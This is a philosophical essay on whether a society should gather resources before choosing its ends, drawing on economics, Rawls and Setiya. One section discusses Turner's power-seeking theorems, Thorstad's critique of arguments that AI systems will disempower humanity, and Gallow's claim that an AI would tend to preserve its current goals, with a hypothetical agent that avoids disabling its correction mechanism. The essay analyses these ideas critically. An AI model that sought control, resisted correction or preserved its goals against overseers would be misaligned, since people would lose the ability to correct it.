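The same subtraction gives 40 in the example of the planets, because waiting is worth 100 if the society learns and 60 if it doesn't. So the whole value of flexibility in that case comes from learning. People who hold on to resources for two centuries without getting better at choosing ends gain only the growth of the resources.

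The valley is a misleading model for the accumulation period in one respect. If the agency preserves the valley this year, it can still develop it next year, but the society can't later recover a good that exists only during the wait. Waiting is then irreversible too, though supporters of the plan tend to treat it as the cautious choice that people can always reverse. If the society gives up *d* because it estimates its value at 30, and learns a century later that it was worth 70, it can no longer choose *d*. Irreversibility therefore gives no general reason to prefer waiting, and the society has to compare what it would lose by waiting with what it would lose by not waiting.

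Economists also disagree about how widely the original result applies. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount developed. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than most economists recognise, for instance whenever information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. But the result fails if people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they are reluctant to accept more at one time in exchange for less at another. If later consumption is a poor replacement for what people give up now, the standard argument for holding back can fail even when only ordinary consumption is at stake.

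### The dividend comparison

Businesses face the same choice when they invest. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that a firm usually can't recover what it has spent on a project, but can delay starting while it learns about prices, costs and the market. A firm that could build a factory but hasn't yet is in much the same position as someone who holds a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price until some date.

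Robert Merton showed in 1973 that exercising a call option early can be worthwhile only if the share pays dividends. Suppose a woman has the option to buy a share that pays no dividends for 100 at any time in the next year, and has 100 in the bank earning 5% interest. If she buys now, she ends the year with the share. If she waits, she ends it with 105. If the share then costs more than 100, she can exercise her option and have the share and 5 left over. If it costs less, she can leave the option unused, and her 105 is worth more than the share. She does better by waiting in either case, even if she is sure today that she wants the share.

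Dividends change this because they go to the owner of the share, not the holder of the option. If the share pays a dividend of 8 during the year, someone who exercises early ends up with the share and 8, while someone who waits ends up with the share and 5 in interest, provided the price stays above 100. That difference is a reason to exercise early. A dividend of 4 would not be, because it is less than the interest.

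In the choice of ends, flexible influence corresponds to the option, and the good worth *d* corresponds to the dividend. A society receives that good only if it settles on an end and acts on it. Outcome-based values yield no dividends by definition, so for people who hold only such values, Merton's rule supports the plan to keep their influence flexible for as long as that is safe and they are still learning. Process-based values can yield dividends, and people who hold them have to judge whether those dividends are large enough to justify choosing an end early, which the rule doesn't determine.

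### Spending some and saving the rest

A supporter of the plan might reply that the society can spend part of its budget on goods that exist only now and save the rest.

Suppose it has 100 units of resources. Spending *x* of them now brings a value of 10√*x*, so that the first unit brings 10 and the second only about 4 more. Each unit saved grows by half and is then worth 1.5. The total is

$$10\sqrt{x} + 1.5\,(100 - x)$$

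The society should keep spending until one more unit spent now brings no more than one unit saved, which happens when 5/√*x* = 1.5, or when *x* is about 11. It then gets about 33 from present spending and 133 from its savings. The total is about 167, compared with 150 if it saved everything and 100 if it spent everything now.

The reply is attractive in the invented example because the first few units do a lot of good now and the society gives up little by spending them. It would also lose little ground to a rival if it spent the 11 units only once. In Christiano's 99-to-1 world, humans who spent 11% of their resources while the AI saved everything would still hold about 98.9% of all savings.

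How much to spend now depends heavily on growth. If savings grew tenfold instead of by half, it would be best to spend a quarter of one unit now, which would add only 2.5 to a total of about 1,000. Supporters of the plan expect enormous growth, so a compromise between spending and saving would leave very little for the present. But this result assumes that a later unit is always worth the same, however many the society already has. If later spending also had diminishing returns, so that *y* units brought 10√*y*, and savings grew by half, the society should spend 40 of its 100 units now.

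The reply applies only to goods that resources can provide. A society can use 11 units to hold more festivals or look after its old people better. But if the good is that the people now alive decide what their civilisation is for, 11 units can't provide any of it while the decision stays open, so the society must again compare *d* with 40.

A society may sometimes be able to divide the decision. The one in the earlier example could commit a tenth of its resources now and keep the rest flexible. If taking part in that smaller decision gave people goods worth 20, the total would be 116 (6 from the committed tenth, 90 from the rest, and 20 from taking part), which is better than waiting with everything. For example, a town might write its own constitution now and leave decisions about the rest of the galaxy for later. This works only if people get a large part of *d* from a small part of the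 decision. Helping to settle the purpose of one town may not satisfy someone who wants to help settle the final purpose of humanity.

### Waiting that never ends

The accumulation period has no end date, unlike a share option, which its holder must use before it expires. If every further delay improves the prospect, people who always choose what is better may wait forever.

Koopmans ran into this problem when he studied how much an economy should save. He wanted a plan that maximised total utility over an endless future, gave everyone equal weight whenever they lived, and allowed for a population that grew at a constant rate. No such plan exists. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains why. Saving brings returns, and it also lets people use up the accumulated capital later in a single burst of consumption. The burst adds more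 utility when more people share in it, and a planner can make their number as large as he likes by delaying it. If the population grows at 3% a year, a burst in a hundred years' time would reach about 19 people for every one alive today, and delaying it another century would multiply that number by 19 again.

The planner therefore always has a reason to postpone, and nobody ever enjoys the splurge. Koopmans called this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". In his study-week paper, he described the problem in terms of sacrifice and wrote that if population size carries any explicit weight, delaying the reward a little longer always increases utility. He concluded that an endless future places mathematical limits on ethics, and expected this to shock his colleagues, who had met no such obstacle in problems about a finite population.

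The philosopher John Pollock invented a simpler case in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. An ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever. Whatever day its owner chooses to drink it, the next day would have been better. But if she always waits for the next day, she never drinks it, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

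Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) discuss a harsher version in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. A man in Purgatory is offered two days in Heaven in return for a day in Hell, after which he will go back to Purgatory for good. He accepts, but at the end of the day, before he goes to Heaven, he is offered two more days there for another day in Hell. Each deal seems to leave him better off, since after *n* days in Hell he is owed 2*n* days in Heaven. He therefore accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell.

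Arntzenius and colleagues argue that the ability to make binding commitments can save even perfectly rational agents from sure losses. If the man could bind himself in advance to stop after a thousand deals, he would come out a thousand days ahead. Stopping after 1,001 would be better still, and no number is best, but stopping after any of them is better than going on forever. They reject the view that each of his choices was rational but the pattern was irrational, because people make decisions one at a time, and a rule about whole patterns would give the man no motive to refuse today's offer.

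Whether the accumulation period resembles this depends on where the gains from waiting come from. Learning alone is a fairly mild case. Suppose that each century of study halves the chance of choosing the wrong planetary policy, starting from one half. The expected value then rises from 60 to 80, 90, 95, 97.5 and so on, approaching 100 without reaching it. The society should keep waiting as long as the next century would gain more than it sacrifices. If each century sacrifices 3 in goods that people can have only at the time, the society should stop after three centuries, because the fourth would gain only 2.5. Even if waiting sacrificed nothing, a society that stopped after ten centuries would miss almost none of the possible gain.

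A society has less reason to stop waiting when its resources grow. If the value of its 100 units grows by 50% each century, the gains are 50, then 75, then about 112, and they eventually exceed any fixed cost per century. The simple stopping rule can also fail here. If waiting costs 60 per century, a society following the rule would stop at once because the first century brings only 50, even though two centuries would bring 125 at a cost of 120. A society that looks far enough ahead will decide to wait, and at every later date it will find that it should keep waiting.

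Discounting the future would stop this. Koopmans (1975), in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, notes that if population grows by 3% a year, utility must be discounted by at least 3% a year for a best plan to exist. Many people object to discounting because it makes later lives count for less. Koopmans was less troubled by it. He thought that withholding permanently higher consumption from people in the far future was "perhaps a pity, but not a sin", since providing it would demand large sacrifices from people now alive.

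Even a patient person can accept some discounting. Koopmans describes a model by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal in which a new technology arrives at an unknown date and may make existing capital worthless. Until it arrives, the planner should act as if the discount rate were higher. People who gather influence run a similar risk. If their influence has a 2% chance each year of becoming useless, growth of less than 2% a year gives them no reason to keep it.

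When growth is faster than the risk, however, waiting longer always raises the expected value of the resources. At 5% yearly growth and a 2% yearly risk of total loss, waiting 200 years multiplies expected value about 300 times, even though the chance that anything is left by then is below 2%. Somebody who maximises expected value will therefore keep waiting, while the chance of ever using the resources falls towards zero.

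The period of gathering resources may have a natural limit, because reachable resources are finite and growth must eventually stop. But space settlement could continue for billions of years, and every benefit of the early period would be long gone by then. Christiano guesses that people would give up a related interim scheme within about a thousand years, which is more reassuring, but this is only a prediction about what people would do.

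A society could instead set a date in advance for choosing its ends. Any date is better than never choosing, but a deadline can distort what people do as it approaches. Koopmans tried a horizon of one century in his growth model and found an "irrational and arbitrary pile-up of consumption" near the end, as the economy ran its capital down to whatever level the planner required. An assembly that had to choose humanity's ends by a certain year might likewise spend the last decades competing for influence rather than thinking about which ends to choose.

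Shiell removes the reward for delay by allowing only plans in which consumption never falls. This rules out splurges, so there is no reason to save for them. Consumption rises to the highest level that the economy can sustain indefinitely and stays there. Early generations save to make this possible, and later ones accept a duty to take no more. Under this rule, more consumption is not always better. A similar rule for ends would set how much influence and confidence are enough, and require people to choose their ends once they have both. The owner of the EverBetter Wine could, for example, decide to drink it on the first day it is better than anything she has ever tasted.

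Such a rule has to bind whoever is in charge when the society reaches its threshold. Waiting another century will look as attractive then as it did a century earlier, and the people who hold the resources will have a sound argument for waiting.

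## Which values general-purpose resources serve

People who gather resources before choosing their ends are betting that the resources will be useful whatever they turn out to want. John Rawls relied on a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published 1971). He supposed that a rational person wants certain things "whatever else he wants", and called them primary goods. Those that a society distributes are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Rawls thought that a sense of one's own worth was also very important.

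Rawls used primary goods to compare people's situations without ranking their aims. There is no agreed way to measure whether a monk is happier than a shipbuilder, but each can generally expect to carry out his own plans more successfully with more liberty and money. Rawls also asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it or their own aims, an imagined situation he called the original position. People in it can't ask for whatever suits their aims, so they ask for primary goods. A society at the start of an accumulation period is in a similar position, except that it really doesn't know what its aims will be.

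Rawls considered the objection that happiness comes from carrying out plans, not from having the means to do so. He replied that his theory doesn't cover what people do with their rights and opportunities, and he assumed that they can adjust their ideas of the good to their situation. That assumption is reasonable for citizens who have to share a country, but it makes the plan to choose ends later look better than it is. If people drop every aim that their resources can't serve, their resources will serve all the aims they have left. Three generations after a fishing village becomes a rich port, its people may want only what a rich port can buy, and the first villagers' wish to go on fishing will have disappeared unfulfilled.

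### Means that suit some lives better than others

In 1973, Adina Schwartz and Thomas Nagel each argued that primary goods favour some conceptions of the good over others. Adrian Piper summarises both arguments in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*. In *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods*, Schwartz argued that people who assume they want more primary goods will help to create a society based on wanting more wealth. Someone who later discovered that she was a socialist would find that society unacceptable. Nagel argued that the concept of primary goods itself favours individualistic aims over aims that depend on relations between people. The people in the original position might therefore commit themselves to arrangements that went against their deepest convictions.

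The socialist in Schwartz's argument objects to having to live among people who have organised their lives around getting richer. Replying that she is free to give her own money away doesn't meet this objection, because doing so wouldn't change how they live. Nagel's objection raises a similar difficulty. Someone who wants to live in a close village where everybody shares the work needs neighbours who want this too. Doubling everyone's income doesn't provide such neighbours, and it may help existing ones move away.

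Piper points out that these objections share an assumption, which she calls the continuity thesis. The thesis holds, among other things, that the people in the original position are mature persons who will go on to live in the society they choose. A defender of Rawls can reply that the original position is only a thought experiment, but defenders of the accumulation period cannot give that reply, because real people would live through the period under whatever arrangements gathering resources required.

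Rawls replied to his critics in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975) and explained his final view in the preface to the revised edition of his book. There he described his first account of primary goods as a serious weakness, because it left unclear whether being a primary good depends simply on human psychology or on a moral ideal of the person. He decided in favour of the ideal. On this view, people have a sense of justice and a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, and a higher-order interest in developing and using both. Primary goods are what they need for this as free and equal citizens over a complete life, whatever their particular preferences.

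This goes some way towards answering Schwartz, since a socialist also needs freedom of conscience and an income. But it doesn't help the plan to choose ends later, because Rawls's revised claim is about what citizens need, and the plan depends on a claim about what people will turn out to want. Rawls's citizens also use their primary goods throughout their lives. Jürgen Habermas objected to treating rights and liberties as possessions like income, because they regulate how people deal with one another and people enjoy them only by exercising them. A society that saves money for two hundred years can't save up its voting in the same way.

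Rawls cared about when people receive even ordinary wealth. He contrasted a welfare state, which redistributes income at the end of each period, with a property-owning democracy, which spreads the ownership of productive assets from the start. He preferred the second partly because it prevents a small group from controlling the economy and, indirectly, politics. A coalition that gathered resources on everyone's behalf and promised to share them out later would run the risk he wanted to avoid.

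### Counting the goals that favour control

The AI researcher Alex Turner studied a mathematical version of the claim that flexibility is useful for most goals. In a small version of his example, which involves no randomness, an agent looks at a black-and-white image of four pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", meaning that nothing it does afterwards affects the image. If it flips pixel 2 instead, it keeps control until the end.

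Turner asks which of these first moves serves more goals. He represents a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible result a number, higher for better results. The answer depends on what kind of result the function assigns numbers to.

Suppose a utility function assigns a number to each observation history, the complete sequence of images that the agent could see. If the agent dies, it can see only one sequence. If it keeps control, it has four choices at each of the 49 remaining steps, so it can produce any of 4⁴⁹ sequences, or about 3 × 10²⁹. Dying is better only if the sequence that follows it has the highest number. If we shuffle any utility function's numbers among these sequences in every possible way, the highest number lands on each sequence equally often, so dying is better in only one out of every 4⁴⁹ + 1 of the resulting variants.

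The same reasoning applies to smaller losses of control. If the first move left the agent able to flip only two of the four pixels, it could still produce 2⁴⁹ sequences. Even then, keeping full control would be better for all but about one in 560 trillion variants.

Suppose instead that the numbers describe states, and that the agent stays in its final state forever and wants the highest average reward. The earlier images then make no difference. A dead agent can end in only one state, while Turner counts sixteen for a living one, since four pixels can form sixteen patterns. The highest number lands on the dead state in one shuffle out of 17, so about 94% of the variants favour staying alive. (Strictly, an agent that has to flip exactly one pixel at every step can finish on only eight of the patterns, because the number of flips determines whether the number of black pixels is odd or even.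 The proportion is then eight in nine.)

Finally, the numbers could be assigned to histories that include the agent's own actions. A dead agent can still choose pixels in 4⁴⁹ different ways, although its choices no longer affect the image, so each first move leads to the same number of histories. We can therefore pair each history that follows one move with a history that follows the other and swap their numbers. This turns every variant that favoured control into one that favours dying, and vice versa, so neither move has an advantage overall. Turner concludes that agents with such goals would tend to look as if they were twitching at random.

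| What the numbers describe | Results possible after dying | Results possible with control | Variants that favour control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | All but one in about 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Final states | 1 | 16 | 16 in 17 |
| Histories of actions and observations | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | Half |

Outcome-based values belong in the middle row. Goals in the top row can also depend on the order and timing of events, and they favour control even more strongly. So caring about how an outcome comes about doesn't by itself make control less useful. The tendency to favour control disappears only when the goals can also distinguish between actions that have identical effects.

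But control can be useful for a goal even when the agent can't delay choosing that goal. Turner's agent knows its goal from the first step. Suppose it kept control but learned its goal only at step 25. If the goal concerned only the final state, the delay would do no harm, because the agent could still finish on any pattern that had been open to it earlier. But if the goal concerned the whole history, the agent could now produce only about one in 70 trillion of the sequences that were open to it after its first move. It would almost certainly have missed the best history, even though it had as much control over the image as before.

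Flexibility can work well in chess when only the result counts. A commenter on Turner's argument described an experiment with chess programs that scored positions at random. Programs that looked further ahead still beat those that looked less far, apparently because they chose moves that left them more possible moves later. The commenter added that suicide chess, in which players try to force their opponents to checkmate them, looks much like ordinary chess for the first half of the game. A player can build a strong position first and then use it for either goal. But a player who wants to win with her grandfather's favourite opening has to play it at the start, and she can't make up for skipping it by building a strong position later.

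### Goals that nobody holds

Turner counts every variant of a utility function, most of which hardly anyone holds. One variant might assign high utility to pressing the third button, then the first, then the fourth, and low utility to the same presses in another order, even if the buttons did nothing. Reading the count as a probability requires treating all the variants as equally likely.

Human process-based values are much more orderly. A woman who wants to bring up her children herself still needs food, a home and good health. Someone who wants to keep her own promises needs the means to keep them. So the even split in the bottom row doesn't show that people with process-based values have no use for resources. That row also includes some goals that aren't process-based because they ignore the agent's actions, and these favour control as strongly as the goals in the top row.

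Many real values combine concern for outcomes with concern for process. In a discussion of Turner's work, someone proposed a goal that gives an agent nothing if it ever disables the mechanism people use to correct it, and otherwise rewards it according to the final state. This agent refuses one action but otherwise benefits from having more options. Nozick's rule against killing one person to save three has a similar structure. People with such scruples can still use flexible resources.

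Turner also notes that one can turn a goal about actions into a goal about observations by including the agent's previous action in the next image it sees. This is consequentializing on a small scale. The dead agent can then see 4⁴⁹ different histories, and the advantage of control disappears from the top row as well. How useful control appears therefore depends on how detailed our description of a result is.

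Turner also notes that the theorems assume the agent acts optimally, and that they don't directly show that money or social influence helps with most goals. In 2023 he added that the argument was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because real AI systems aren't optimal and the rewards used to train them aren't goals. These objections affect predictions about AI systems but don't change the counting. Turner's proof doesn't cover human values, and anyone who applies it to them has to assume that human aims resemble utility functions and that holding money resembles keeping control of the pixels.

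Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticises results of this family, including Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorem about states. He addresses the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He distinguishes the claim that something would help achieve many goals from the claim that agents with those goals will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The plan to gather influence before choosing ends requires both claims, because resources must be useful and people must be willing to do what it takes to get them.

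A count of variants tells us little about an actual person, as one of Thorstad's examples shows. Suppose someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her, and that correct moral values rank helping her first. If we shuffle the four values among the four actions, three quarters of the variants favour something other than helping, but nobody would conclude that a moderately decent person is likely to attack her. Likewise, the table's near-unanimity for observation histories doesn't show that a particular person's values require control, nor does its even split for actions show that someone else's values can do without it.

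In another example, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which an agent can do nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem about states implies that most variants favour going there. One could object that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this objection, but it relies on what the agent values rather than on the number of states. The usefulness of resources also depends on what their owner values. A fortune that can buy a million kinds of wallpaper does little for someone who wants a friend, just as a longer menu can be worth no more than a shorter one in Kreps's formula.

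Thorstad also reports a narrower result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. If we assume little about how an AI's designers will shape it, we can infer only that it will tend to preserve its options, preserve its current goals and leave less of the future to chance. The tendency to preserve current goals could work against the accumulation period, which is meant to let people's goals improve. Gallow also argues that an AI might lose options by disempowering humans, for instance by having fewer agents to interact with. People who gather resources could lose options in a similar way. A coalition that bought every independent island could no longer offer anyone an independent neighbour, even if it could offer land to anyone who wanted it.

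Using resources to serve one value can also damage another. Thorstad examines a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent adds up how much it values the states of different regions of the universe. They prove that the agent will take resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever this brings a gain elsewhere. It will also take them from a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in that region. Suppose a coalition values the traditional life of a valley at 30. If it acted like the agent in this model, it would take the valley's resources once they could bring more than 30 elsewhere, however much that disrupted life in the valley. Thorstad replies that such trade-offs are familiar and that designers could restrict them, for example by forbidding some acts outright. A coalition could likewise rule out taking the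 valley's resources, but it would have to do so before it had finished choosing its ends.

### An AI that serves every goal equally well

If people with different values all rely on AI systems, it also matters whether the systems serve those values equally well. An AI might be excellent at raising profits and poor at helping people live good lives, because profit is easier to specify. Even if it obeyed everyone, it would gradually shift the world towards aims that are easy to specify. Alignment researchers call a method of pursuing goals value-neutral if it doesn't favour some goals over others. If everyone gains access to such a method, each person's share of influence should stay the same.

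One proposed measure looks at how unevenly the method helps:

$$N(f,Y)=\operatorname{stdev}_{y\in Y}\bigl[V_y(f(y))-V_y(\text{no-op})\bigr]$$

Here *Y* is a set of goals, *f(y)* is what the AI does when given goal *y*, *V<sub>y</sub>* is the expected value of a course of action judged by that goal, and "no-op" means doing nothing. For each goal, one calculates how much better the AI does than doing nothing, in units comparable across goals. One then takes the standard deviation of these gains, which measures how widely they are spread. If three goals each gain 10, the result is 0 and the AI is perfectly neutral between them. If two gain 10 and the third gains 1, the result is about 4.2.

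People discussing this measure raised two difficulties that are worse for process-based values. One person asked what happens if the set includes goals that nobody can advance, such as making perpetual motion machines. Any AI that helped with ordinary goals would then appear biased, because it couldn't help with these. Process-based values include goals that an AI can't achieve by doing the work itself. If a woman wants to climb a mountain unaided, an AI that carries her to the top doesn't give her what she wants.

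The AI can still help her indirectly. It can pay her rent while she trains, or stop a company from running a cable car to the summit. Carlsmith's security guard similarly protects the children and leaves their upbringing to the parents. So an AI can be fairly neutral in providing the conditions people need for their various activities, but for some activities it can provide only those conditions.

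One could rescale the measure by comparing each gain with the largest gain that any AI could bring to that goal. An AI that protected the mountain and otherwise left the climber alone might then get the highest possible score for the climber's goal. But an AI could also score as perfectly neutral while making people a thousand times better at building cities and only slightly better at climbing unaided. The city-builders could then outbid the climbers for the mountain.

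Another participant asked why people couldn't tell an AI to limit how hard it pursues the values it understands until it has worked out the others. This might protect a value that is difficult to specify, such as living well. It wouldn't protect a value that concerns something people can do only while the AI is still working that value out. The measure wouldn't show this loss either if the set *Y* contained only goals about final states, because it compares only the goals in the set.

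### When deciding later loses nothing

Resources don't have to serve every possible value for the plan to work. For any particular good, people lose nothing by deciding later whether to pursue it if their resources stay safe and four conditions hold:

1. The good's worth depends only on how people finally use their resources.
2. They can convert those resources into the good.
3. The good is still available when they choose.
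4. The person or group that chooses later is one that the present holder of the resources would accept.

Suppose a society is unsure whether it wants a giant telescope on the Moon. Its members don't mind who builds the telescope or when, money and machines are enough to build it, and the Moon will still be there in five centuries. If they also trust their successors to judge whether the telescope is worth having, they can leave the decision to those successors.

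But even if the Moon is still there and the successors are wise, the society may care where the money comes from. If it raises the money by seizing other people's land, some of its members may no longer be proud of the telescope. The first condition then fails, because the telescope's worth to them depends on how the society got the resources as well as on what it finally used them for.

The second condition fails for goods that money can't buy. For instance, if the society wants another nation's trust, it can pay for embassies and keep its agreements, but it can't exchange its savings for trust when the accumulation period ends. Turner's count is mainly relevant to this condition. It is some evidence that control helps an agent reach many different states, but we can't tell from it whether money can secure a particular human good.

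The third condition can fail even for outcome-based values. Suppose people want a certain species of frog to exist and don't care who saves it. If it dies out while they are gathering resources, they may not be able to bring it back, however many resources they have. They would lose less if another species could replace it in every way they cared about, but they might not learn whether one could until the frog was gone.

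The fourth condition is the hardest to check. Successors may disagree with the people who saved the resources, provided those people would accept how the disagreement arose. A woman may be glad that her great-grandchildren reject the telescope if they have studied the matter carefully and found something better to do. She would have reason to object if they rejected it because a company had spent two centuries persuading them to want only its own products. The successors would be satisfied with their choice in either case, so their satisfaction can't show whether the condition holds, and the woman may no longer be alive to ask.

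## Experiences and activities that cannot be kept for later

The frog might survive until people have chosen their ends, in which case they would have lost nothing by waiting. But a woman who skips tonight's concert can't attend it later. She can save the ticket money and spend it next year, though only on a different concert.

Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, explained why by counting time among the things people use up when they consume. He assumed that people don't enjoy what they buy directly, but combine it with their own time to produce what they enjoy. Seeing a play takes actors, a script and a theatre, and it also takes some of the playgoer's time. Not every hour will do, since a free Monday morning is no use for a play on Saturday night, and Becker's model allows hours at different times of the day or week to count as separate inputs. In the simplest version,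 a person's choices have to satisfy

$$\sum_i p_i x_i + w\sum_i T_i = V + wT$$

where $x_i$ is the quantity of goods that activity *i* takes, $p_i$ is their price and $T_i$ is the number of hours it takes. The hourly wage is $w$, income from other sources is $V$, and $T$ is all the time the person has. The right side is her full income, which she would earn if she worked every hour. The left side is what she does with it, counting each hour she doesn't work as wages given up.

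Suppose the concertgoer earns 20 an hour. The ticket costs 40 and the concert takes three hours, in which she could have earned 60, so the evening costs her 100. If she works instead and saves the 100 at 5% interest, she will have 105 next year, enough for a ticket and three hours off work. In effect, she has moved three free hours from this year to next.

She can do this only while she has working hours to give up. If she normally works eight hours a day, her savings can free at most eight hours of any later day. People whose wealth multiplied during an accumulation period would soon reach this limit, with all 16 waking hours free and far more money than they could use in them.

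Linder (1970) similarly argued in *The Harried Leisure Class* that the affluence of rich countries is only partial, because it consists of access to goods while time becomes scarcer. He called the idea of "total affluence" a logical fallacy. Becker likewise argued in his *Nobel Lecture* that time becomes more valuable as goods become more abundant, since a day still has 24 hours even though economic and medical progress has lengthened people's lives.

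Zeckhauser went further in *Time as the Ultimate Source of Utility*, arguing that the only ultimate source of utility is how people use their time. He called this position extreme, and it is too extreme for anyone who wants the frog to outlive her, since she will have no time left to use once she has died. It is more plausible for concerts, walks and conversations, which exist only while people spend time on them.

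The hours of an accumulation period will pass whether or not anyone has chosen humanity's ends, and people can still spend them at concerts. If AI systems do most of the work, people may even have more free time than they have now. They lose experiences only if they must give them up to work or save, or if the experiences depend on having already chosen an end. Only these losses belong in *d*, the value of what a society gives up by waiting.

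Becker's model suggests one way such losses could grow. If the concertgoer's wage doubled to 40, the same evening would cost her 160, including 120 in forgone wages. Becker showed that when wages rise and other income falls enough to offset the gain, people shift away from activities that take a lot of time. Without that offsetting fall they might not, because richer people can also afford more time off. But in an economy that grew quickly and still needed human labour, an evening off would mean giving up more pay every year, and people might keep postponing it for that reason.

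### Activities with and without an end point

How much someone loses by putting off an activity depends partly on whether the activity has an end point. In *The Midlife Crisis*, Setiya (2014) finds this distinction in a difficult passage of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*. Some actions are incomplete as long as they continue. A man building a house has not yet built it, and a student learning a proof has not yet learned it. Other actions are complete at every moment. Someone looking at a mountain has already seen it, and someone living well has already lived well.

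Setiya calls activities of the first kind *telic*, from the Greek word for a goal, and activities of the second kind *atelic*. Walking home is telic, because the walker has finished when she gets there. Going for a walk is atelic, because she can stop but there is no point at which she has completed the activity. (Aristotle lists walking among the incomplete actions, but the scholar Aryeh Kosman suggests that he meant walking from one place to another.) In MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, Setiya adds parenting and time with friends to the atelic activities.

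Whether delay does more harm to outcome-based or process-based values can depend on how long it lasts. Suppose two friends each have ten summers of good health left. Ruth wants to build a boat, which will take her three summers, and Daniel wants to go sailing. Daniel loses a summer of sailing for every summer they wait, but Ruth can wait seven and still finish her boat. If they wait eight, she no longer has time to finish it, while Daniel can still sail for two summers.

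If Ruth only wants the boat to exist, she can wait even eight summers, because she can pay somebody else to build it. Her value is then outcome-based, and money can satisfy it at almost any date. Gathering resources first suits projects like this, provided that people remain able to finish them. Delay threatens Daniel's sailing more, because money cannot give him back the summers he has missed.

Ruth may also want to build the boat with her own hands. Most projects can be valued both for the result and for the activity. In Setiya's example, friends build a matchstick model of a baseball stadium. They might spend time together in order to finish the model, or build the model in order to spend time together. Suppose they put the model off for thirty years and then order one from a workshop. Those who wanted the model now have it, but those who wanted to spend evenings together building it have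 not got what they wanted.

Postponing an activity can deprive people of something even when the activity is worth doing only because its product is worth having. Setiya suggests that composing music has value because listening to music does, but he argues that this doesn't mean someone who could always listen instead would have no reason to compose. A society that postponed composing for two centuries could therefore deprive its members of something, even if it acquired all the music anyone could want.

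One could object that a finished project stays in a person's life because she can look back on it. Setiya accepts this, but notes that looking back is itself an atelic activity. It takes time, and someone who finishes late has fewer years for it. Her memories will also differ. If Ruth buys her boat at seventy, she can admire it as much as one she built at forty, but she can't remember building it.

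Setiya also discusses John Stuart Mill, who at twenty was working to reform society. Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for "could be completely effected at this very instant", and realised he would not. Setiya thinks Mill had devoted his life to a project that would leave him with nothing more to do once it succeeded. Mill was imagining something like what the plan is meant to provide, which is enough influence to bring about whatever state people finally want. His answer is weak evidence against wanting that state, because he was depressed when he gave it and the people the reforms would have helped would gladly have had them at once. But it suggests that people who spend their lives working for a result may want the work as well.

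Setiya advises people to care more about atelic activities, such as walking. A person has what she wants from a walk as soon as she is walking, and a walk uses hardly any resources. People in a society that is saving can therefore walk, talk and study while giving up very little growth in their investments, so they would gain little by putting these activities off.

Setiya recognises that this advice has a limit. People spend time with friends by doing something together, usually a project with an end point. If villagers enjoy each other's company mainly while building things together, they would lose some of that company by postponing all building until they had decided what to build. They could find smaller projects in the meantime, but they might not enjoy them as much.

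### When a later experience is as good

Supporters of waiting can argue that a later concert will do just as well as tonight's, even though tonight's can't be kept. A woman who lends her neighbour a bag of flour doesn't mind getting a different bag back, and perhaps most experiences can be replaced in the same way.

Some experiences can be kept for later. A family cancels a week at the sea in June because of work and goes in September instead. The weather is as good, the same people come, and the children enjoy the beach just as much. If the family wanted a week at the sea together, it has lost nothing by waiting.

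But the September week has to be an extra one. If the family would have gone in September anyway, it has had one holiday instead of two. This is easy to overlook over a long period. Someone who gives up her yearly holiday for twenty years and then goes back to taking one every year has not made up for any she missed. She would need twenty extra holidays and the time to take them. If the wealth she had helped to gather paid for forty more years of good health, she would have more than enough time.

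Having more time later doesn't always help. A father might work through his daughter's childhood so that he can retire early and be with her every day once she is grown. They may enjoy those days very much, but they won't replace reading to her when she was five. He could have another child and read to that child at five. That might be enough if he wanted the experience of bringing up a small child, but not if he wanted to be there while this daughter grew up.

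The daughter has even less chance of replacing what she missed. If the family was too busy to let her play, free afternoons at thirty would not give her a childhood. Her younger brother having a happy childhood wouldn't replace hers either, even if she was very glad for him.

Suppose a man keeps putting off visits to his 85-year-old mother until she dies. He can still have long dinner conversations with other people, and some may be funnier than the ones he had with her. If amusing conversation was all he wanted from the visits, these can replace them. More likely, he wanted to see her in particular, which he can no longer do.

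In all these cases, a later experience replaces an earlier one for a person if it has everything that made the earlier one worth having to her, and if she can have it in addition to what she would have had anyway. It doesn't replace the earlier one if she cared about something that will be gone by then, such as a particular person or a stage of life. Goods that depend on someone's role in events often can't be replaced because the events will be over.

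As with Sen's last mango, the rule should count only the features of an experience that matter to the person. Otherwise every experience would be irreplaceable, because its date could be listed among its features. The family didn't care which month they went on holiday, so September did just as well as June. September would not have done as well if the parents had wanted to be at the sea on their twentieth wedding anniversary, which fell in June.

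Two people can skip the same experience and lose different amounts. A visit to an old woman, for example, may be company that her lodger could replace later, but it may be irreplaceable for her son. So nobody could list the experiences that can be kept for later just by observing what people do. Anyone planning a long period of gathering resources would have to ask people what they cared about in the things they were giving up.

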